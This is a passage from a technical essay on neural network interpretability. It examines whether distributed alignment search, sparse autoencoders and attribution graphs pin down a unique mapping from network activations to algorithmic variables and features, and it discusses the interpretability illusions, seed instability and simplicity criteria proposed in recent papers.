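Some maps were hard to learn. The algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50% with all three classes of map, although further tests suggested that the trained network still contained the information and that the reversible network was too small to extract it. On the language task, maps trained on one set of names scored poorly on sentences with new names. Geiger and colleagues note that the maps were hard to find, which is true for the first-object algorithm but hardly fits the perfect scores on untrained language models.

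### How good is the case for linear maps?

Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma: if we allow flexible maps, a high score is weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm, but if we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. Researchers met the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a variable from activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable on its own, and researchers have not agreed on how to decide how powerful a probe should be.

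Linear maps are a reasonable choice because a layer starts with weighted sums of activations, so it can easily use information stored along a direction. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and several other tasks. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a flexible map with eight steps scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The score for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, as we would hope from a method that measures what the network has learned.

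Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but couldn't turn it into a formal argument. They also noticed that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, so even a linear map may supply some of the answers.

The known exceptions differ in how serious they are. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. No single direction captures a circle, but a rotation can still isolate its plane. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn count such cases as linear because they define linearity as the ability to add and scale features, and a feature may have several dimensions. The networks that store repeated symbols along a single line are a more serious exception.

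A network's representation can look non-linear because we have chosen the wrong variable to look for. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a network trained on games of Othello stored the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear version by asking whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and which colour that player is, in the same way that XOR depends on two bits.

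### An illusion that needs only a rotation

False explanations can also be accepted when only linear maps are allowed. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 when the text is in French and 0 when it is in English, but no later layer uses it. The second unit would make the network reply in French if it were active, but it is 0 on all ordinary inputs because the network normally chooses the language of its reply elsewhere.

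The base text is in English, so the units hold (0, 0), and the source text is in French, so they hold (1, 0). Here are three swaps:

| What we copy from the French run | Activations after the swap | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The first unit | 1, 0 | None, because later layers ignore this unit |
| The second unit | 0, 0 | None, because it was 0 in both runs |
| The diagonal direction between them | 0.5, 0.5 | The second unit becomes active and pushes the reply towards French |

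The diagonal appears to store the language of the text and control the reply, but the network doesn't use it this way in an ordinary run. DAS could find the diagonal because it is only a 45° rotation from the units.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, describes this illusion. It requires a "disconnected" direction that correlates with the feature but has no effect, and a "dormant" direction that has an effect but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. Using more dimensions doesn't rule out the illusion, because the added directions can be nearly constant and leave the result unchanged. A layer with many units probably has plenty of nearly constant directions.

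In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also qualify as illusions, so a test based on the definition can reject explanations that Makelov's team would accept. They also think the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions.

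Part of the disagreement concerns directions that have no effect on later layers. The rotated AND network shows that an explanation isn't always wrong to use one. The network's output depends only on the sum of the hidden units, so moving along (1, −1) doesn't change the output. But the correct explanation assigns p the direction (0.94, 0.34), which is 0.64 times (1, 1) plus 0.30 times (1, −1), so it also uses a direction that doesn't affect the output.

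This example doesn't justify the French diagonal, because both parts of p's direction vary on ordinary inputs, while the second French unit never does. It makes sense to check whether a swap produces activations that the network never has in normal use. A 2025 paper by Satchel Grant and colleagues separates harmless cases from "pernicious" ones, in which the swap activates a normally inactive pathway. The theorem's proof depends on mapping every mixed point to a vector that no ordinary input produces.

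### Gender that controls the number of a verb

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found false explanations that don't need a dormant direction. They take one direction that separates inputs by some feature, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and another that steers the output, such as towards "is" or "are". A linear map can link the two, so that swapping the subject's gender changes whether the verb is singular or plural. They call the result a parasite feature.

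They also prove that an invertible linear map can make this link whenever the two classes are far enough apart. Suppose a swap moves the activations along the steering direction by k times the difference between source and base along the separating direction. Along the separating direction, the classes lie on opposite sides of zero, each at least d away from it and at most w wide. Along the steering direction, the output changes once the activations pass t on one side of zero or −t on the other. Every input lies within m of zero along this direction and at least g from the nearer threshold.

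If the source and base come from different classes, the swap has to carry the activations past the far threshold, so 2dk must be greater than m + t. If they come from the same class, the swap must not cross a threshold, so wk must be less than g. A suitable k exists when

(m + t) / 2d < g / w

This condition doesn't require the two directions to be related. The condition is easiest to meet when each class forms a tight cluster, which is common in trained networks. A general linear map can use any k, but a rotation can pass on at most half the difference between two perpendicular directions, as in the French example. The theorem's version for rotations therefore needs stricter assumptions.

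The experiments used a class of maps only slightly larger than rotations. After rotating the activations, a map could also stretch or skew two of the coordinates. After training, such a map made a Pythia model with a billion parameters continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The model had learned English grammar, so there was no reason to expect it to contain such a rule. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

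### The carried one

The second case involves a variable that researchers had already proposed, whereas nobody would seriously propose the gender rule. To add 27 and 64, we add 7 and 4, carry a one, and get 91. A benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model stores whether there is a one to carry. If the hypothesis is right and we replace this variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 81 to 27 + 64.

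Searching over rotations did not find the carry variable, although the model gets over 99% of these sums right. Searching over the larger class of maps found one that changed the answers as predicted. A researcher could reasonably have concluded that the carry was already there and that rotations were too simple to find it.

Sutter and colleagues give several reasons to think that the map had linked two unrelated directions. They moved prompts to many points in the map's plane. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. In a genuine case, where the subject's grammatical number controlled the verb's, inputs already lay in the region that produced their own answer.

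They also removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that addition hardly depends on the plane, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Stronger evidence is that the same class of maps could connect the carry to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10. The activations did contain information about carrying, but what that information controlled depended partly on the choice of map.

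Despite these results, Llama might still have a carry variable that is stored non-linearly. The definition of a parasite feature also requires the two directions to be causally independent, but the team doesn't define causal independence exactly. We can rely on grammar to judge this for gender and verb number. The carry and a change of 10 are closely related in arithmetic, so there we have to rely on the geometry and on what happens when we remove the plane.

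Parasite features are also a different problem from having several algorithms to choose from, because a mapping could be a parasite even if it were the only one that passed the test. In the example of the subject's gender, the mapping picks out real information and has a real effect, and only the connection between them is false.

### Cheap implementation, costly explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. On their account, if any mapping is allowed, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They still think the definition is useful because such a mapping gives us control. We can use it to find which change to the network corresponds to each change in the algorithm, and to change one variable without disturbing the others.

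They even see something constructive in the theorem, and compare it with results showing that any agent that behaves successfully in a certain way must have a matching internal structure. In principle, the proof is a recipe for controlling the network in terms of whichever algorithm we prefer.

They deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. We are reluctant to say that the strange circuit with D₁ and D₂ runs the original algorithm, and they attribute this to our standards for a good explanation. We have usually seen only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on new inputs or after more training, but an artificial mapping is little help with that.

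This resembles Schweizer's attitude to the bucket of water. It also keeps Chalmers's view that implementation is objective, but weakens his reassurance that most systems don't implement most computations. That remains true only because the inputs and outputs differ. Interpretability researchers usually want to choose between algorithms for the same task, and the unrestricted definition no longer rules out any of those.

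The argument from control is weaker than it looks. In the AND example, we can make the network answer "true" by "setting Z to 0", but only because we already found activations that lead to "true" and assigned them to that intervention. Anyone who can set both hidden units freely could do the same without mentioning Z, so the algorithm organises our control of the network without adding to it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention without this showing where the network represents each variable. The constructed map for AND meets the agreement requirement, but it doesn't show which part of the network compares p and q.

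Geiger and colleagues also say that if we only wanted to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to imagine what more we could ask for. This seems too generous, because even if we know the AND network's answers to all four of its inputs and have no plans to train it further, we might still ask what would happen if one hidden unit failed or if noise made its activation a little larger. The mapping to p and q helps with both questions because it describes how each unit combines the inputs, whereas the mapping to Z doesn't help because it was built only to get the swaps right.

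They could naturally extend their view by answering that these are also "what if" questions, which a good explanation should cover. But then the changes we care about must include some that we can describe without the mapping, such as removing a unit. If the mapping alone determines which changes count, we can always choose one that passes.

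## Do methods that extract features find one set of features?

Researchers must propose a variable before they run distributed alignment search. Other methods need no such proposal and return a list of directions from a large collection of activations. Researchers then read the texts on which each direction is active and try to name it. If every run returned the same list, the activations would determine much of the state mapping, and researchers would only have to name the directions.

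### Rotating a layer

The obvious directions to start with are the units themselves, but a network's behaviour often gives no reason to prefer them. Let h be a layer's activation vector and W the weights that read it. If we rotate the activations with a matrix R and undo the rotation in the weights, the next layer receives the same numbers as before:

(W R⁻¹)(R h) = W h

For example, a unit with weights (2, 0) turns the activations (1, 1) into 2. Rotating both by 45° changes the activations to (0, 1.41) and the weights to (1.41, 1.41), and the result is still 2. If we also rotate the weights that produce the activations, the network gives the same outputs as before, although its units have different activations.

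The argument fails if something between the two sets of weights acts on each unit separately, as ReLU does. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). There is therefore more reason to treat the units just after a ReLU as the right axes.

In a transformer, the argument applies mainly to the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) credits Nelson Elhage and colleagues with establishing that this vector has no favoured axes. According to *ARO* (2026), an exact match requires building the same rotation into the vectors for the input tokens (words or pieces of words), every layer, and the output weights. A common normalisation step doesn't prevent this, because it divides the vector by its overall size, which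 a rotation doesn't change. But *Off-Axis, On Purpose* names two exceptions: normalisation with a separate factor for each unit, and output weights that can't be changed.

Training can also favour certain axes. Adam, a widely used training method, sets a separate step size for each weight, so its results depend on the coordinates. In a small matrix-fitting task in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the coordinates changed Adam's final matrix by about a third of its size. Plain gradient descent reached the same matrix to within rounding error, and so did Adam when the axes were only swapped or reversed. No axes were better for Adam on average in that task, but in real networks the original axes can be better. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained significantly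 worse in rotated coordinates, while *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotation had little effect on the image network ResNet-50.

It is less clear whether separate training runs end up with the same axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that a list of features from one Pythia language model failed on another with the same architecture, but that a single fitted rotation recovered 85–99% of the variance in the activations. It concludes that each model's axes are roughly a random rotation of every other's. Its evidence includes the fitted rotation's distance from no rotation and the spread of its angles. Randomly reordering the units and reversing some of their signs would probably give similar results on both measures, so this evidence doesn't rule out favoured axes within each model.

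The rotation argument doesn't imply that all directions are equally good, either. When we rotate the activations, any direction that stood out in the data rotates with them and still stands out. Most methods for extracting features look for directions that describe the activations sparsely, with only a few active at once.

### Sparsity and the choice of axes

Suppose a layer has two units and represents "blue" as (1, 0), "square" as (0, 1) and a blue square as (1, 1). Let the cost of a description be the sum of its coordinates, ignoring minus signs. This is called the L1 penalty. Here are the costs with the original axes and with axes turned by 45°:

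| Input | Original coordinates | Cost | Turned coordinates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Square | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Blue square | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41, 0 | 1.41 |

Both descriptions are exact, so the choice between them depends only on cost. If s inputs have only one of the properties and j inputs have both, the cost is s + 2j with the original axes and 1.41s + 1.41j with the turned axes. The turned axes have the lower cost when j is more than about 0.71 times s. With 60 single inputs and 40 joint ones, the cost is 140 with the original axes and 141 with the turned axes. With 50 of each, it is 150 with the original axes and 141 with the turned axes. No angle in between has a lower cost than both.

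So the data determine which features we find, and these may not be the features the network uses. With 50 inputs of each kind, a successful search finds the turned axes even if the next layer has one unit that depends only on "blue" and another that depends only on "square". Repeating the search wouldn't reveal the problem, because every successful search would find the same axes.

The result changes again if we allow a third direction. A list with "blue", "square" and a separate direction for blue squares has a penalty of s + 1.41j, which is lower than the penalty for either pair of axes whenever single and joint inputs both occur.

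### When is the answer provably unique?

The general task is called dictionary learning. The dictionary is the list of directions, and each data point has a sparse code that specifies how much of each direction to add. We can always reorder the directions, or double the length of one and halve its coefficients. The dictionary is identifiable if these are the only changes that keep the codes equally sparse.

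*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that gives conditions for finding only one set of features. The theorem assumes that each data point is an exact sum of at most k directions. It also requires the spark condition, meaning that two different codes with at most k non-zero entries never produce the same point. The dictionary with three directions meets this condition for k = 1. It fails for k = 2, because (1, 1) is both "blue" plus "square" and 1.41 times the third direction. In general, the condition can hold only if the layer has at least 2k units.

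The data must also show the directions in enough different combinations. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) gives a number of random samples that is sufficient. Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k directions from a dictionary of m. The coding is then unique with a probability of at least 1 − β if the number of samples is

N = C(m, k) × (k + 1) / β

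For 16 directions, three active at a time, and a probability of 95%, this comes to 44,800 samples. For 16,384 directions with 64 active, a realistic size for a language model, C(m, k) alone is more than 10¹⁸⁰. Fewer samples may well be enough in practice, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Real activations are also unlikely to be exact sums of a few directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that recovering codes from noisy data requires further conditions, such as that no two directions are too similar. It adds that whether dictionaries learned from neural networks meet these conditions is poorly understood. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result that holds when the number of features is unknown and may exceed the number of units, but it too limits how many features can be active in one data point. *Feature Superposition in Neural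 Networks* (2026) points out that a method can produce a good reconstruction even when such conditions fail, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that they hold.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

The most common tool for learning a dictionary from a neural network is a sparse autoencoder, a small network with two parts. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from f:

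f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as ReLU. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and each entry of f says how strongly that direction is active. Researchers call such an entry, together with its direction, a latent. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises codes that aren't sparse. In the standard design, σ is ReLU and S is the L1 penalty. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps only the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. With either design, training may find a good dictionary that isn't the best one, and the random starting weights can affect which dictionary it finds.

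### Different random seeds

To measure this effect, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they paired by encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both pairings.

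Two runs with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average run still had no match in any of the other eight runs. For Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

The threshold of 0.7 is fairly generous because it allows an angle of about 45°, so "blue" and "blue square" in the example above would count as the same feature. In a layer with hundreds of units, two random directions would almost never be that close, so the shared latents aren't a coincidence, but two matched latents may still differ in meaning.

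Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. The model may therefore have far more features than one dictionary can hold, with each run finding a different selection. But this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because we would then expect larger dictionaries to overlap more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

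### Can training be made consistent?

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M, paired the decoder directions from different runs, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.80. They argue that researchers should report such a score routinely, because otherwise they would have to interpret thousands of features again after every new run.

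The similarity score depends strongly on how often a latent is active, averaging 0.51 among the rarest latents and 0.96 among the most common. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated how closely the explanations of paired latents agreed, using a scale from 1 to 10. The pairs with the most similar directions scored 8.3, and those with the least similar scored 1.7.

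The average of 0.80 and the overlap of 42% are different measures, but that explains only part of the gap, since about 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries and a different part of the model, and they chose the settings for each type of autoencoder that gave the most consistent features. This may also be why they found TopK among the most consistent types, whereas Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than autoencoders with an L1 penalty.

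Song and colleagues also used artificial data with known features, so they could check whether consistent features were the right ones. In one test, the data had 16 true directions in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and the dictionary size matched the number of true features. TopK found directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for the L1 design. When they gave the autoencoder 160 latents for 80 true features, the match with the truth was still 0.95, but the match between runs fell to 0.77. Several latents could represent the same true feature about equally well, and different runs kept different ones. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree even if each contains nearly all the right features.

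### What changes from run to run

A later study used enough seeds to estimate how often each individual feature comes back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the seventh layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. They also compared several types of autoencoder:

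| Type | Average number of active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose's ranking of TopK and L1. The L1 design is more stable but reconstructs the activations less well. More training improves stability only up to a point. The unstable share of the TopK features fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

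The unstable features contributed less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them from the reconstruction did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Substrings, such as a few letters inside a word, also appeared much more often in explanations of unstable features (39%) than in explanations of stable ones (11%).

Yet together, the unstable features occupied nearly the same region of the activation space in every run, and that region had fewer dimensions than the one for the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the region stays the same across runs while the axes found inside it change. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The method recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but it recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. The rotation problem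 can therefore return on a small scale when many features share a few dimensions. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

Ordinary measures of quality can miss these differences. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Even 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction close to that of the full run. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features strictly matched those of the full run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. They also prove that, as the dataset grows, training on a fixed fraction of it leads to the same features as training on all of it. The proof assumes that all the best dictionaries contain the same features, so it can't be evidence that they do.

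### Larger dictionaries

Even a perfectly consistent method would not determine how large the dictionary should be. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, to find out whether a larger dictionary adds new features or only divides the old ones more finely.

Their method, called stitching, adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the stitched dictionary probably represents the same information twice. A latent usually added new information if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

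Larger dictionaries did both. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of those 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on text where this latent was active, so that dictionary was missing something.

Other latents were finer versions of old ones. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way to write data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. A larger dictionary can also combine features. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, but an autoencoder with nine can have one for each coloured shape. A blue square then activates one latent instead of two, which makes the code sparser without adding any information. The third direction in the two-feature example made the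 code sparser in the same way.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the explanations of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

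This is good evidence that many latents aren't basic units, but it doesn't show that their parts are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something that its parts don't capture. The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, so its size had to be chosen too. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits their task. They aren't sure that a single correct set of features exists.

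### Features of untrained networks

People tend to trust a feature when they can say what it means. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that trust is justified by training autoencoders on networks that hadn't learned anything. The researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix.

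For every autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had a large language model explain each one. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether markers in a text showed where the latent was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially in larger models. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it occurred.

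Autoencoders may score well on random networks because even these networks usually give the same word a similar vector each time, which lets an autoencoder find a direction for that word. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The high scores therefore show that the latents track something in the text, but not that the network learned to compute it. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

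Stability is more informative here. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few features were stable, although many still had high-scoring explanations. Checking whether features recur across runs can therefore reveal some that only look meaningful. It would miss artefacts of the sparsity penalty, such as the turned axes in the two-feature example, because they would recur in every run.

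### Circuits between features

Researchers also use extracted features to draw circuits. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a model's output on one prompt. It usually relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations they are given.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how to build such a graph:

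1. Replace certain layers of the model with their transcoders.
2. Run the prompt, and hold the attention patterns, normalisation factors and ReLUs at the values they have on it. The rest of the calculation is then linear.
3. Make a node for each input token, each active feature and each possible output.
4. Calculate the contribution of each node s to each later node t as A = a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the weight that connects it to t.
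5. Remove the connections with very small contributions.

The graph's nodes are dictionary entries, so a different dictionary gives a different graph. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, acknowledges that the graph is useful only if the features correspond to meaningful concepts rather than arbitrary directions.

Suppose an output adds the two units in the layer with "blue" and "square", so a blue square gives 1 + 1 = 2. With the original axes, the graph has two nodes that contribute 1 each. With the turned axes, it has one node with an activation of 1.41 and a weight of 1.41, which contributes 2. Both graphs are exact, but they show different numbers of causes. Removing small contributions can make the difference larger. If we delete every contribution below 1.5, the first graph loses both its connections and the second keeps its only one.

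Most real transcoders aren't exact, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) includes error nodes for whatever they fail to reproduce. These nodes help show that a dictionary is missing something, but they don't help in our example, where both dictionaries reproduce everything and divide it differently.

We can't use interventions to choose between the two graphs either. Removing the "blue" node should lower the output from 2 to 1, and removing the single node in the other graph should lower it to 0. Both happen, so each graph correctly predicts the results of its own interventions, as with the two algorithms for XOR.

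Researchers often merge related features into "supernodes", a step that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate. If we merged "blue" and "square", the two graphs would look the same. Merging should therefore make a graph less sensitive to how finely a dictionary splits its features, but somebody has to decide which features belong together.

Some findings may survive a change of dictionary even if individual features don't. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve equations from physics and found an average cosine of only about 0.35 between matched features from different autoencoder runs. But it also measured how concentrated the causally important features were, and this measure stayed stable when the researchers retrained the physics networks themselves. An attribution graph could be tested directly by training several transcoders from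 different seeds, drawing the graph for the same prompt with each, and keeping only the connections that appear in all the graphs after merging.

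## Which further requirements narrow the choice of mapping?

A feature that recurs in every training run can still be an artefact of the training method, and a mapping can pass every interchange intervention because someone designed it to pass. Researchers have therefore proposed further requirements, such as that a mapping should predict what the network does on new inputs or be simpler than its rivals. We could also accept a family of equivalent mappings instead of looking for a single one. How much of this we need depends on what we want to do with the mapping.

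### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues argue that a mapping explains a system's success when it also covers new cases. In their example, a child solves the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. We explain this by saying that she checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to solve the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows without more practice. If she fails with arrows, the state we called "these two are the same" represents sameness only within some limited range of objects.

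They expect a mapping to generalize if its states are "native" to the way the system works, but not if they are foreign to it. For example, suppose we give the rotated AND network a fifth input, (1, 0.9). Rotating the hidden activations back by 20° gives 1 and 0.9, which is close to p = 1 and q = 1, so this mapping predicts "true". The network outputs 0.02, which does mean "true". The artificial mapping for "p and q differ" makes no prediction for this input, because we fixed it at only sixteen points and could extend it to the rest of the plane in any way that kept it invertible.

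The rotation doesn't always predict correctly. For (0.9, 1), the output is −0.05, or "false". This failure is informative because it reflects how much more p adds to the network's sum (1.28) than q does (0.60).

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether located variables help predict if a language model, Llama 3 8B, has answered a question correctly, without looking up the right answer. They used five tasks, including judging whether a price lies between two limits and completing a sentence with the right name. They located each task's variables on ordinary inputs with distributed alignment search, then altered the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, such as changing the currency or adding typing errors.

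Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on the new question and record its values on the located axes.
2. Copy these values into runs on several ordinary questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Check how often those runs now give the answer that the algorithm predicts for the copied values.
4. If they usually do, predict that the model's answer to the new question is right.

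The reasoning is that if the model handled the new question with its usual algorithm, the copied values should have their usual effects. Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe that they trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5:

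| Task and inputs | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, usual currency | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, usual language | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The probe was better on ordinary price questions, but most of its advantage over guessing disappeared when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten altered settings. It helped less when the researchers knew little about the algorithm. It scored 0.785 on ordinary multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, compared with 0.810 for confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions share little except their format.

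These results are good evidence that a well-located variable can carry over to new inputs. The study didn't directly compare native mappings with artificial ones, because all its mappings were linear. However, Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps scored poorly on sentences with new names, as Geiger and colleagues would expect.

Predicting correctness can also separate mappings with similar intervention scores, and Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the mapping that predicts better. They found some variables, apparently in earlier layers, that had high interchange intervention accuracy but predicted correctness poorly. The model probably computes these variables whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

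Some freedom remains in the mapping, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a variable changes no prediction about the output. The choice of new inputs also matters, as it did for the two circuits in the XOR network.

### Simplicity and other virtues

When two explanations predict equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect such preferences from the philosophy of science and define them mathematically. For example, accuracy is the probability an explanation assigns to the data it was fitted to, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to later data. They treat fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

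An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. The artificial mapping for AND does badly by this standard. We let the mixed point (1, 3) stand for the activations (2, 2), but we could have used (3, 3) and passed the same tests. However, the formula only compares an explanation with its near neighbours, so two very different explanations can both be hard to vary.

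Simplicity is harder to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures, which can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. In the last section's example of three colours and three shapes, the dictionary with nine latents is simpler than the one with six if we count active latents, because it needs only one per object.

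Now count bits instead, assuming that the nine coloured shapes are equally common and that writing down a direction takes 1,000 bits:

| What the description language allows | Bits per object, six latents | Bits per object, nine latents | Shorter in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One colour and one shape" | log₂ 9 = 3.17 | log₂ 9 = 3.17 | Six latents, by 3,000 bits |
| "Any two of the six" | log₂ 15 = 3.91 | log₂ 9 = 3.17 | Nine latents, after about 4,000 objects |

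So the simplest dictionary depends on the language of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's notation allows for this, since they measure the length of an explanation relative to a background theory.

The objection is serious but limited. We could add the rule "one colour and one shape" to the weaker language, and the description with six latents would again be shorter if the rule took fewer than 3,000 bits to state. Somebody would still have to think of the rule. In general, translating between two sufficiently expressive languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, so a large enough difference in length remains whichever language we use. A small difference may only reflect the choice of language.

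Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an earlier study of sparse autoencoders that replaced sparsity with description length. They say this prevented unwanted splitting of features, gave a principled choice of dictionary size and made the features unique. The features are presumably unique only for a given way of counting bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say interpretability still lacks an agreed measure of simplicity.

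Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks tend to learn solutions that can be described briefly. If so, an algorithm's simplicity is evidence that the network uses it, and not just a convenience for us. But networks also memorise answers or combine unreliable rules of thumb, and in those cases a simple algorithm would describe them wrongly.

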